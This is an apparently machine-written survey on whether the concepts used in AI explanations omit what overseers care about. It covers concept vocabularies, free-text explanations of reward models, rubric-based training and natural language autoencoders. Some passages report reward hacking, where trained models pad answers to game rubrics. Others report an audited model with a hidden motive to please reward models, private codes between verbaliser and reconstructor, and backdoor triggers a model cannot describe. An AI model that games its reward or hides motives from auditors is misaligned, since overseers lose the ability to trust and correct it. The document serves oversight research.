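An "other" box with space to write would help the person who saw the danger and closed the form, but it may not solve the whole problem. The sample credit form has such a line, and the regulation still has to forbid lenders from ticking the nearest listed reason instead. This is only a hint about how overseers would behave, because lenders may have motives for being vague that overseers lack. But for both, ticking a listed reason is quicker than writing a new one.

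People can't use an "other" box to voice an objection they haven't formed, as the written answers in Correll and colleagues' experiment show. None of the experiments described here measured how often people use an "other" box after reading an explanation, or compared such a box with a fixed menu. Peng and colleagues came closest by varying the type of question, but their participants had no preferences outside the list.

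A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could show two groups the same explanation with a known gap, then give one group a menu of responses and the other a blank text box. Asking everyone afterwards whether they had noticed the gap would distinguish people who missed it from people who noticed it but had no way to report it.

People can object without words if a system lets them simply reject its explanation. *Talking Back* (Dix, Turchi and colleagues, 2025) describes Query-by-Browsing, a system that infers a rule for selecting database records from those a user has marked as wanted or unwanted. In some versions, the user can reject the rule without giving a reason, and the system looks for another. This keeps the objection on record without putting it in the wrong category. But if every new rule uses the same columns and the user's reason depends on something they don't include,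 the user may have to keep rejecting rules.

Dix and colleagues also suggest that people could explain their judgements to the system in free text. This would let them introduce concepts the system doesn't have, but the system would first have to detect that the text contained a new concept.

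## Does explaining in free text remove the limit?

A language model can produce any word in the language, so if it explains itself in ordinary sentences and people reply in the same way, nobody has to write a list of concepts first. The user in the ladder world could type "stay out of the storage area", and the limits described so far would seem to apply only to older kinds of interface.

Free text lets people and systems say more than a fixed list does, and it has done better in several recent experiments. But it leaves two problems unsolved. A correction works only if the system links its words to the right things, and an explanation helps only if it is true of the system.

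### Reward models with named attributes

Developers often train a language model using a reward model, which learns from human judgements to score answers. Most reward models give each answer a single number and no reason. The one in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) first scores an answer on ten attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. The reward is a weighted sum of these scores. The weights depend on the prompt, so correctness can count for more in a medical question than in a request for a poem, but the limits of a weighted sum still apply to any one prompt. An overseer who dislikes flattery also has no flattery attribute to adjust. They could raise the weight on honesty, but an answer can flatter somebody without saying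 anything false.

To ground the attributes, the model learns from labels that record which of two answers is better on one attribute. Ten labels for every pair of answers would be expensive, so the model requests the labels it expects to learn most from:

expected information gain = uncertainty of the average prediction − average uncertainty of the individual predictions.

The individual predictions come from different versions of the model that all fit the data so far. Suppose two versions each give a 50% chance that answer A is more readable than answer B. Their average is also 50%, so both terms equal 1 bit and the gain is 0. If one version gives 90% and the other 10%, the average is still 50%, but each version is fairly sure, with an uncertainty of only 0.47 bits. The gain is then 0.53 bits, and the model asks for that label. (The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, apparently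 by mistake.)

The attribute scores improved faster this way than with randomly chosen labels. But the model predicted overall preferences about equally well whichever labels it received, so a developer who checked only those predictions could miss badly grounded attributes. The labels also came from GPT-4o rather than people, so "honesty" here reflects GPT-4o's judgment of what is honest. And however uncertain the model is, it can select labels only for its ten attributes, which don't include flattery.

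### Explaining a reward model without a list

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, dropped the list. Their system looks at two answers that a reward model has scored and writes short descriptions of behaviours that might account for the difference. It checks each description in two ways:

1. Another language model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer. The score should rise.
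2. The same model removes the behaviour from the higher-scoring answer. The score should fall.

In one example, which asked why cattle can fly, the proposed explanation was that the reward model gives higher scores to answers that respond directly before giving context. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the weaker answer raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03. Moving the denial further down in the better answer lowered its score from 7.06 to 5.75. The explanation passed both checks, but the first edit also made a muddled answer clearer, which may account for part of the rise.

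The table shows the share of explanations that passed both checks on 300 new pairs of answers for each reward model. In the first column, GPT-4o chose three attributes from a fixed list for each pair. In the second, GPT-4o wrote its own explanations. In the third, the small model Qwen3-4B wrote them after training.

| Reward model | Fixed attributes | Free text, untrained | Free text, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
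| FsfairX | 21.1% | 35.6% | 48.4% |
| Skywork | 23.1% | 35.0% | 41.4% |
| RM-Mistral | 19.2% | 38.1% | 42.9% |

Only the comparison between fixed attributes and untrained free text is evidence about the effect of vocabulary. The trained model had also learned to prefer explanations that passed the checks over ones that failed, and this step alone raised its result on FsfairX from 32% to 48%.

Even the comparison between the first two columns is confounded. Methods with fixed attributes use broad ones, such as correctness, clarity and informativeness, while He and colleagues' prompt asks for behaviours that a small edit could add or remove. They also tell the editing model not to correct mistakes or add facts. If those instructions applied to the fixed attributes too, it is hard to see how the model could have made an answer more correct or informative.

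The checks count any change in the right direction, however small. If every edit moved the score up or down at random, about a quarter of explanations would pass both checks. The fixed attributes did slightly worse than that, which may mean the editing model often failed to make a usable edit.

The advantage for free text is smaller on another of the paper's measures. A language model read one explanation and both answers, then predicted which answer the reward model had scored higher. For FsfairX, its predictions were correct 74.5% of the time with fixed attributes and 74.6% with untrained free text. For the other two reward models, untrained free text led by 3 and 7 points. Training raised free-text accuracy much more, to 91.6% for FsfairX. So a larger vocabulary probably helps, but feedback from the reward model accounts for much of the method's success.

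The free-text explanations did identify causes that a designer might not have listed. He and colleagues looked for cases where RM-Mistral disagreed with human raters and an explanation passed both checks. They found six tendencies, including favoring padding, polished language, repetition of the user's own details, and precise statements of uncertainty. For example, "You can expect around 70% accuracy" might score higher with a confidence range attached, even if the range added nothing useful.

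They then rewrote answers that people had rejected so that each showed one of these habits, and trained the reward model to keep scoring them below the answers people preferred. This training raised RM-Mistral's score on RewardHackBench, a test of whether superficial tricks fool a reward model, from 70.2 to 78.7. An equal amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2, so most of the gain came from having more data. On a second test of bias, the rewritten answers raised the score from 69.0 to 74.5, while ordinary data raised it only to 70.1. General ability fell slightly, from 63.5 to 62.2. For Skywork, the rewritten answers beat the ordinary data by less than half a point on both bias tests.

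GPT-5.5 grouped and filtered the explanations, and no overseer decided which habits were faults. The experiment shows that free-text explanations can identify an unlisted cause and that developers can act on it. It doesn't show that people would pick out the same causes from the text.

### Rubrics that leave things out

A rubric is a list of criteria in ordinary language that a grader, usually another language model, checks one by one. Developers use rubrics to train language models on questions that have no single correct answer. The people who write a rubric can use any words, but its vocabulary is fixed once training starts, and the model earns points only for what the rubric mentions.

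Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, had people write roughly 10 criteria for each general question and 18 for each expert one, but they argue that such lists are still incomplete. Suppose a question asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant fact about solubility gets the same score as one that adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, though a chemist would rank the second higher.

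The paper also limits how much harm an omission can do. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the listed and omitted criteria, then in each training step

error in the direction of training ≤ S × total weight of the omitted criteria,

where S measures how strongly the model's answer probabilities respond to changes in its parameters. Omitting a criterion that carries little weight can therefore do little damage per step. Omitting one that carries a lot of weight may do much more, although the actual error could be far below the limit.

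As a remedy, Rezaei and colleagues have a language model compare answers from the model in training with answers from an earlier version, and write new criteria for differences that the rubric misses. This improved results by up to 8% over training with fixed rubrics. But because a language model writes the new criteria, they may not be the ones that the people who wrote the rubric would have added.

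A later experiment suggests that training can exploit what a rubric omits. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on medical and scientific questions, using a fairly reliable grader. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, while judges who saw no rubric preferred the original model's on 78.4% (figures from *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, 2026).

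About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that an answer met by including something, such as a particular fact about pregnancy. The trained model met more of these by writing longer answers with more claims, but its answers became less accurate, less concise and less relevant. This fits what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model predicts for attributes that a proxy omits, except that these attributes didn't reach any lower bound.

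However, the judges in both groups were language models, and Mahmoud and colleagues describe the link between the criteria and the decline as a correlation. The medical model also kept improving on HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions, though HealthBench also uses rubrics and may reward some of the same habits.

Bad grounding did a different kind of damage when Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to grade answers to medical questions. The rubric named what its authors wanted, but the grader accepted answers that didn't provide it. Three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly credited early in training, and 65% later on. With the more reliable grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

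A rubric can also list every relevant criterion without determining which answer is better. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, give the example of a visitor who asks how to get to a campus. Answer A names two ways to travel and mentions the cost. Answer B recommends one option in at most 12 words. Each satisfies two of the four criteria, and the rubric doesn't specify how to weight them. If the two that A satisfies weigh 0.35 each and the other two 0.15 each, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30, but B wins by the same margin if the weights are reversed.

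Pan and colleagues gave six language models the exact result for each criterion and told them to declare no winner when the criteria conflicted. The models still picked a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 conflicts. When a model chose the same answer regardless of the order in which the answers appeared, that answer always won on more criteria, even though the instructions banned majority voting. In a similar test, models that reasoned before answering broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgements. But when GPT-6.1-sol, an OpenAI reasoning model, read actual answers and a rubric that left the trade-offs open, in 29.8% of 400 conflicts it failed to state the assumption it needed. An overseer who read such a verdict would see familiar criteria and might not realise that the model had supplied the priorities itself.

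### Putting a model's internal state into words

Explanations of a reward model concern its scores, but an overseer may also want to know what a language model is computing as it writes. At each step, the model produces activations, long lists of numbers that encode what it has computed so far. Earlier tools describe an activation as a combination of items from a fixed vocabulary, such as features that another network has learned to detect.

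In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published a method without such a list. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together, both of which start as copies of the model they explain:

- The verbaliser receives an activation and writes a short text about it.
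- The reconstructor receives only this text and tries to reproduce the activation.

If h is the original activation and ĥ the reconstructed one, training reduces the reconstruction loss, which is the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

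where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If guessing the average gave a mean squared error of 0.5 and the reconstruction gave 0.15, the FVE would be 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The explanations in the paper reach 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the text to be readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled even as the FVE rose. The researchers therefore begin by training both models on summaries in which another Claude model guesses what a language model would be thinking about at a given point in a text. This gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, which reinforcement learning then raises.

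The audit of a deliberately misaligned model in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the clearest evidence that free text can name a cause missing from a fixed vocabulary. The model had odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, which all served a hidden motive to do what it believed reward models would score highly. A fixed set of learned features contained one for chocolate in recipes but none for the motive, while the verbaliser's text sometimes named the motive outright. Access to these texts helped automated auditors, though they still missed the motive in most attempts. When they couldn't search the training data, auditors found it in 12% to 15% of attempts with the texts and less than 3% without them.

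Free-text descriptions of a model's activations can also contain things that the model fails to report when asked. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to judge a writer's native language, a blogger's age group or the period when a book was written. It was more accurate from descriptions of its own activations than from the original text under almost every wording of the question. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did better from the original text alone, so the descriptions would have had less to add.

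### What the missing variance might contain

With an FVE of 0.7, the text fails to recover 30% of the variance in the activations. That remainder need not matter. It may consist largely of noise, or of details about earlier wording that have no effect on what the model does next. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared explanations for three Claude models, those for Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE but did best on four of the five tests of whether they contained known information. (The models differed in other ways too.)

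But the remainder could include what an overseer is looking for, because variance measures how much activations differ from one another, not how much those differences affect behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one activation in a thousand contains a sign that the model plans to deceive someone, and that this sign moves the activation by as much as activations typically differ from their average. If the text captured everything except that sign, the FVE would still be about 0.999, because such a rare sign adds very little to the total variance.

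Bazzani and Mossing found that the text can become less useful even as the reconstruction score improves. Early in training, the text improved on all of their tests. Later, the reconstruction kept improving, but the text became less informative about a book's historical period and the methods a model used to solve mathematics problems. They suggest that details useful for reconstruction may have displaced details useful to an auditor.

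They also give two other reasons why useful information may be missing. The activation may not contain it, or the verbaliser may not yet have learned to express it. An overseer who reads the text can't tell which reason applies. If the explanation used a fixed list of concepts, the overseer could at least check whether "deception" was on it. When free text doesn't mention deception, there may have been none, or the text may have left it out.

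### Invented details

The explanations can also include things that weren't in the prompt. When the model read a couplet about a rabbit, one explanation referred to the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. Another correctly said a passage was about Korean historical records but named a source that the passage didn't mention. According to *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, an Alignment Forum post about the method, 64% of the claims about themes in the explanations for Opus 4.6 were right, compared with 28% of the claims about named entities and 24% of the claims about details.

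An overseer can check these claims against the original prompt, but can't check a claim about the model's motives this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to look for themes and repeated claims, since claims that recur across neighbouring words are more often true. They also found that deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the pattern was too noisy to establish whether any one claim was true.

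False claims survive because the reconstruction loss penalises them only when they make the reconstruction worse. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed one claim at a time in explanations of a small open model's activations and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. The reconstruction depended detectably on only about 2% of the specific claims. The true share is probably higher, because the test often missed information known to matter, but the reconstruction still seems to depend mainly on the gist of the text. Many of the specific facts were probably not in the activation.

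The Alignment Forum post reports a more extreme test, which repeated the training on a small model but had Claude make the initial guesses false. After reinforcement learning, 99.3% of this model's claims were implausible, yet its FVE was 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a version that had started from ordinary guesses. The ordinary version was not much more reliable, since only 7.6% of its claims were plausible. One possible reason the FVE stayed high is that Claude kept quoting the last word of the passage correctly even when it made up the rest, and an explanation that describes little beyond that word can still give a fairly good reconstruction.

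Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem is the reconstruction criterion itself. Successfully reconstructing an activation from a text shows that the text is enough to identify the activation, but a text can do that while describing the activation wrongly. Similarly, a library's shelf mark is enough to find a book but gives very little information about its contents.

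In the worst case, the verbaliser and reconstructor would develop a private code, in which false wording reliably stood for something else. Dingeto found such codes in every standard run of an artificial test with known answers. When he replaced the reconstructor with one trained separately, the coded wording lost most of its effect, while true statements kept theirs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of codes in their own explanations. Paraphrasing the text, shuffling its points or translating it into French reduced the FVE only slightly. Hidden codes have been shown to be possible, but invented details are the more immediate problem for people reading these texts.

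Training the verbaliser to make true claims only partly helps. Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for claims that a language model could verify against the prompt, and the text became more accurate. Applying the reward throughout training made the text vague and hesitant, so they used it only briefly at the end. The reward also made the text less likely to mention concepts they had inserted into the activations. It covers only claims that somebody can check, which excludes most claims about what a model intends.

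### Editing an explanation to change the behaviour

If an explanation describes something the model actually uses, editing the explanation should change what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this with Opus 4.6 and a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had written the second, the verbaliser's text indicated that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The experiment then had four steps:

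1. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" throughout the text.
2. The reconstructor turned both the original and the edited text into activations.
3. The researchers subtracted the first activation from the second, which gave the direction of the change.
4. They added a scaled version of this change to the model's real activation at the end of the line and let it continue.

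When the change was large enough, no lines ended with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one that ended with "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the one reconstructed from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on an older model.

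A second experiment weakens the explanation that the edit simply made the word "mouse" more likely. The researchers asked the model for an odd number but included an instruction that appeared to reward even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and applied the difference in the same way. The model gave odd numbers more often than after a random change of the same kind, even though the edit didn't mention any number to choose. However, the model's behaviour in this set-up was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

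These edits are like concept interventions, except that the overseer can use any word. Each edit still changes only one response, and the overseer can edit only what the text mentions. If the text hadn't mentioned rhymes, the overseer would have had no "rabbit" to replace, and an added sentence about mice might not have matched anything the model was using.

### What remains when any word is allowed

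Free text removes the need for a designer to foresee every objection. An overseer can tell the paint robot not to carry paint over people, even if nobody put "passes over a person" on a list. The robot still has to detect people below its path and connect them with the overseer's words. Having a language model that writes fluently about safety doesn't guarantee that the robot can do either if another part of the system plans the path.

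People can also mean different things by the same word. Pan and colleagues studied data in which each rater scored pairs of answers on several named criteria and also gave an overall verdict. They looked at pairs where one answer scored at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. Picking the winner from a rater's own scores contradicted that rater's verdict in only 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons, while using other raters' average scores contradicted it in 28.8%. The gap was similar when they used a single other rater's scores, so averaging didn't cause it.

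The 0.6% figure is some evidence against the worry about omissions, since the named criteria captured almost everything that decided a rater's verdict in these cases. But these were only the cases in which the criteria didn't conflict, and raters may have adjusted their scores to fit a verdict they had already reached. The 28.8% figure could mean that raters defined the criteria differently, or that they agreed on the definitions but read the answers differently. Either way, a system that learned "helpful" from some people would often misjudge what another person meant by it, even though everyone had the same words available.

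Other concepts have no words at all. If AlphaGo's move 37 reflected a pattern that no human had thought of, a verbaliser could only approximate it with existing words, unless people coined a new one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the related possibility that a model can't express some of what it encodes. For instance, a model trained to misbehave whenever a secret trigger appears might respond to the trigger without being able to describe it. They haven't found this to be an obstacle in their audits so far, but are unsure whether their method would detect such a trigger. A high FVE would offer little reassurance about a trigger that almost never appears.

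## How can an overseer test whether concepts are missing?

Reading a system's explanations is a poor way to find out what they leave out, so an overseer needs other checks. An overseer can look for unnamed causes by having the system report events that its vocabulary fails to explain, or by having researchers measure how well its concepts predict its decisions. To find unnamed preferences, the overseer can ask people to compare outcomes that have the same description.

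### When the search for an explanation comes up empty

Sreedharan and colleagues' system searches for an explanation of why a user's plan would fail. If it finds none, it reports that its list of concepts is incomplete.

As an invented example, suppose the hospital robot tries to open a ward door and fails. Its vocabulary has four concepts: "lights on", "carrying a tray", "corridor empty" and "daytime". The real reason is that a porter has locked the door, and no concept covers that. Only "lights on" was true when the door failed to open. The search goes like this:

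1. It lists the concepts that were absent: "carrying a tray", "corridor empty" and "daytime". The door may require any of them.
2. It samples a state in which the door opens. A robot is carrying a tray by day, and the corridor is busy. The door evidently doesn't need an empty corridor, so the search strikes out that concept.
3. In another state, the door opens by day for a robot without a tray. The search strikes out "carrying a tray".
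4. In a third state, the door opens at night. The search strikes out "daytime", and nothing is left.

Suppose the porter unlocks the door every morning and locks it every evening. The search never reaches the state in step 4, so it doesn't rule out "daytime", and the system explains that the door stayed shut because it wasn't daytime. That explanation will be right on most days, but on a public holiday no porter comes and the door stays shut in daylight. That failure might expose the gap, because "daytime" was true and so can't be the missing precondition.

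If a concept is true in a share p of the states where the action works, it survives n independent samples with probability pⁿ. A concept that is true in half of those states has a 0.1% chance of surviving ten samples. One that is true in 99% of them has a 37% chance of surviving a hundred, and one that is always true is never eliminated. Such stand-ins are probably common, since many of the concepts that players named for Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, were correlated, and some referred to the same thing.

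The search for costs can also signal that a concept is missing. In one Sokoban variant, a push costs 10 from a pink cell and 1 from any other. Suppose the vocabulary has no concept for pink cells. The system's plan costs 12, while the user's plan has eight actions, including two pushes from pink cells, and costs 26. For each action, the search finds the lowest cost it has seen when the listed concepts hold. Without a concept for pink cells, the same concepts also hold on ordinary cells, where a push costs 1. The search can therefore show only that the user's plan costs at least 8, which doesn't explain why it is worse than a plan that costs 12. If adding more of the listed concepts doesn't raise this total above 12, the system reports a gap.

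### False alarms, and a test nobody ran

The signal can also appear when no concept is missing. Suppose the door opens if it is unlocked or if the robot carries a pass, and both concepts are on the list. The search assumes that an action needs all of its preconditions at once. Each concept is absent in some state where the door opens, so the search rules out both. A designer can avoid this false alarm by adding "unlocked or carrying a pass" as a single concept.

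Errors in grounding also cause false alarms. Sreedharan and colleagues found that some of their less accurate classifiers missed the right concept in a state where the action worked, so the search eliminated that concept and had none left. This can happen even with accurate classifiers. The ones for *Montezuma's Revenge* were 99.72% accurate on average. If a classifier misses a concept in 0.28% of states, and its errors are independent, a strict search has about a 24% chance of wrongly discarding that concept within 100 samples where the action worked.

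The researchers therefore switched to probabilities. If q is the probability that the action requires a concept, and f is the share of all states in which the concept is true, then seeing the concept in one state where the action works changes the probability to

q / (q + f × (1 − q)).

The probability of a concept that is true in a fifth of all states rises from 50% to 83%, but for a concept that is true in nine-tenths of states, it rises only to 53%. The search drops a concept only when its probability falls below 1%.

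With this version, the search found the right concept for all four failures in *Montezuma* and for every Sokoban variant. Its average confidence was above 99% in the two Sokoban cost variants, but only about 50% for the three failures on *Montezuma*'s first screen. The right concepts for those three failures, such as "not on the rope", are true almost everywhere.

In all of these experiments, however, the right concept was on the list. Sreedharan and colleagues didn't test whether the system would report a gap or use a substitute if that concept were removed, so nobody knows how often the signal appears when a concept is missing. The experiment would take little extra work, since they already had the games, the classifiers and the correct answers.

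Their user study doesn't fill this gap. Of 20 people, 19 preferred an explanation that named the missing precondition to one that only pointed out the failed action. For explanations of cost, the main text reports that 16 of the 20 preferred the version with concepts, while the appendix gives 14, which would not be statistically significant. People also rated how complete their chosen explanation was, averaging 3.5 and 3.2 out of 5. These were correct explanations, so the middling scores don't point to missing concepts. The few people who commented mostly wanted to know more about the game, such as which actions would have worked.

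The signal also depends on what the user asks, because it concerns only why one plan fails or scores lower. It can't reveal an unnamed preference. In the original ladder world, has_broken_ladder fully accounts for the 2 points the user's plan would lose, so the search succeeds and nothing triggers a report of a missing concept.

### How well the concepts predict the system's decisions

A broader check covers many decisions at once. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, defined a completeness score:

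completeness = (best accuracy from the concepts alone − chance) / (accuracy of the full model − chance).

One way to estimate the best accuracy achievable from the concepts alone is to cut a trained network in two. A small extra network uses only the concept scores to approximate the data that would normally pass through the cut, and the rest of the original network produces a decision from that approximation. The resulting accuracy is put on a scale where 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means equal to the full model.

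In one experiment, a model classified film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. An algorithm found four concepts in the model, each a cluster of similar phrases. Together they scored 0.97, meaning they preserved 97% of the model's accuracy above chance. Chance was 50%, so the concepts alone must have given an accuracy of about 0.5 + 0.97 × 0.4, or 88.8%.

One missing concept can bring the score down to 0. Suppose a model answers yes when an odd number of 20 independent concepts are true, and each is true half the time. Someone who knows whether 19 of them are true can still only guess the answer. This example is extreme because every decision depends on every concept. When only some decisions depend on the missing concept, the score can stay high because it is an average over all decisions.

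The cartoon-robot tests by Skirzyński and colleagues show how. With the incomplete concept list, the fully corrected model was 85.7% accurate, while the ordinary network reached 88%. These figures come from two separate models and not from Yeh and colleagues' procedure, but putting them into the formula gives

(0.857 − 0.5) / (0.88 − 0.5) ≈ 0.94.

A vocabulary that scored 0.94 would probably pass most reviews, but the corrected model was right about only 77% of the robots with unfamiliar feet. A separate score for those robots, still divided by the ordinary network's overall lead over chance, would be 0.27 / 0.38, or about 0.71. Yeh and colleagues calculate a separate score for each class of answer in this way. That helps only if the gap depends on the class, and here it depends on the shape of the feet. An overseer would know to score the robots by foot shape only after finding the missing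 concept.

### Newer scores, and what a low score means

*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) compares the concepts with the model's outputs instead of with the right answers. It defines the completeness error as the smallest root-mean-square difference between the model's outputs and anything that could be computed from the concepts.

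Kůr and colleagues' error fixes a weakness in Yeh and colleagues' older score, which can be high even when the list of concepts omits what drives the model. Suppose an x-ray model relies on a hospital tag that sometimes misleads it. A list of medical concepts without the tag might predict the right diagnosis just as often as the model does. Yeh and colleagues' score would then be close to 1, but Kůr and colleagues' error would count every x-ray on which the tag changed the output.

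They also prove an upper limit on the error. If a second network can rebuild the model's internal data from the concepts, then

completeness error ≤ L × reconstruction error,

where L is the most that the model's output can change per unit of change in the internal data. A perfect reconstruction therefore guarantees that the concepts are enough to reproduce the outputs. But this is still an average. If the concepts reproduce the output exactly for 99% of inputs and are off by 1 for the rest, the error is √0.01, or only 0.1.

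Some measures called completeness don't test whether concepts are missing. *CBM-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for concept bottleneck models, ranks a model's concepts by how much they matter to the right answer. It removes them one at a time, then starts again with none and restores them. Models score well if a few concepts account for most of the accuracy. The score shows how the evidence is spread over the concepts a model has, so a model could score well while lacking a concept it needs.

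A low score also does not prove that a concept is missing. According to *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), a final step of the wrong form reduces accuracy and increases leakage, just as a missing concept does. In the example of the hospital robot's light and sound, a final step that used a weighted sum would perform badly even though both concepts are on the list.

Economists have a way to separate these two problems. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, compare a theory with a lookup table, which finds the best single prediction for each combination of features. No rule that uses only those features can do better on average, given enough data. Their measure is

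(error of a naive guess − error of the theory) / (error of a naive guess − error of the table).

Researchers found that a leading theory of how people value gambles was 95% complete, although its predictions still had large errors, so improving on it will require new features. The best theory they tested of how people imitate random sequences was only 24% complete, so there was plenty left to learn from the existing features.

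The same comparison works for a vocabulary. On the robots with unfamiliar feet, the corrected model already did as well as its concepts allow, so the remaining errors must come from the concept list, not the final step. But a lookup table needs many cases for each description, and 20 concepts allow more than a million descriptions. The table also can't distinguish a missing concept from real randomness.

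### Why a complete explanation can still omit what people value

All of these scores are based on the system's decisions or the right answers to its task. In the original ladder world, the four concepts would predict the agent's choice of ladder perfectly, so the score would be 1 even though the storage area would still be missing. A low score, meanwhile, may come from an unnamed cause that no overseer would mind.

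Yeh and colleagues point out that their score can also measure how well concepts explain a set of labels, with no model involved. If the labels were an overseer's own verdicts, the score would measure how well the concepts explain the overseer's preferences. But that would require verdicts on a great many outcomes, and a low score might only mean that the overseer was inconsistent. Asking people about the cases that the vocabulary can't distinguish is more direct.

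### Asking people about outcomes with the same description

A vocabulary can express an overseer's preferences only if the overseer is indifferent between any two outcomes with the same description. This suggests a test, though apparently nobody has published a trial of it on an explanation vocabulary:

1. Record many outcomes and work out the description of each.
2. Select pairs with identical descriptions.
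3. Show each pair to several people, in random order and without the system's explanation, and ask which outcome they prefer.
4. Count how often they all agree, and compare this with the number expected by chance.

Leaving out the explanation matters because it might discourage objections, as the longer explanations did in Correll and colleagues' experiment.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that three people judge each of 300 pairs of outcomes. If they have no preference and choose at random, all three pick the first outcome with probability 1/8 and the second with probability 1/8, so on average they would agree on a quarter of the pairs, or 75. Suppose they instead agree on 132, or 44%.

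Let s be the share of pairs on which people really share a preference. If they always agree on those pairs and choose at random on the rest, then

0.44 = s + 0.25 × (1 − s),

so s = 0.19 / 0.75, or about 25%. The vocabulary hides a shared preference in roughly one pair in four. The standard error of the 44% is √(0.44 × 0.56 / 300), or 2.9 percentage points. Dividing by 0.75 gives 3.8 points for s, so the 95% interval runs from about 18% to 33%.

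About 76 of the 132 unanimous pairs reflect a shared preference and 56 are coincidences, but these totals don't show which pairs are which. To find out, the overseer could show all 132 to three new people. The overseer could expect them to make the same unanimous choice on all 76 pairs that reflect a shared preference, but on only one in eight of the coincidences, or 7. More than nine-tenths of the pairs that passed this second test would then reflect a shared preference, and these are the ones to study for a missing concept.

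### What the estimate assumes

The 25% depends on several assumptions, and some of them are doubtful:

- People who share a preference always express it. If each of them picks the preferred outcome only 90% of the time, they agree on 73% of the real pairs instead of all of them. The same 132 unanimous pairs would then imply that s is about 40%.
- People without a preference choose independently and at random. If they all lean towards the sharper video clip, they will agree more often than chance predicts, and the test will report a preference about the outcomes that is really about the clips.
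- The pairs provide independent evidence. If a few people judge all of them, or many pairs come from the same few runs, the true interval is wider than 18% to 33%.
- The descriptions are correct. If a classifier overlooked a tilted tin of paint, people may prefer one outcome for a reason that is already on the list. The remedy is then a better grounding, not a new concept.

Noise can make similar methods report gaps that don't exist. *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (2021) describes a way to infer from an agent's actions what it can't see. In a simulation, a colour-blind agent had to collect green objects and avoid red ones. When 30% of the agent's actions were noisy, a version of the method that didn't account for noise inferred blind spots the agent didn't have.

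Agreement also reveals only preferences that people share. If half prefer a path by the window and half prefer the opposite, their answers look random even though everyone has a firm view. Researchers could test a single overseer by showing them the same pairs twice, some weeks apart. Random answers would match half the time. If 80% matched, the share of pairs with a stable preference would be about (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 60%, although remembering earlier answers might inflate this estimate.

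### Published relatives of the test

The closest published method tests experts instead of vocabularies. Alur, Laine and colleagues asked in *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) whether emergency doctors use information that a standard risk score leaves out. The score uses nine inputs, such as pulse and blood pressure, to predict which patients with gastrointestinal bleeding will need urgent care. It doesn't include whether a patient takes blood thinners, which can make bleeding worse.

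The researchers paired patients who were identical on all nine inputs, then swapped the doctors' decisions within each pair. If the doctors knew nothing useful beyond the nine inputs, a swap would be as likely to remove mistakes as to add them. Of 1,000 swaps, 42 added mistakes, 2 removed them, and the rest made no difference (p < 0.001). So the doctors were using other information, though the test doesn't show what it was.

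Comparing accuracy would not have revealed this. The doctors' decisions were right for 55% of patients, while admitting everyone with a score above 7 would have been right for 79%. But that rule would have sent home about a quarter of the patients who needed care, while the doctors sent home about 1%. An overseer can likewise have information that the vocabulary lacks and still make worse decisions overall than the system.

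Alur and colleagues could check decisions against what happened to the patients. Preferences have no such record, so the test for vocabularies has to rely on agreement between people or on one person's consistency. Exact matches also become scarcer in both tests as the number of features grows. When the researchers paired almost all of their 3,617 patients, 265 of the 1,808 pairs did not match exactly. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) relaxes the requirement for exact matches by grouping cases that no predictor in a chosen class can usefully distinguish, even if their features differ. If the chosen class were weighted sums of the concepts, a similar approach might also find preferences that are inexpressible only because the system adds up its concepts.

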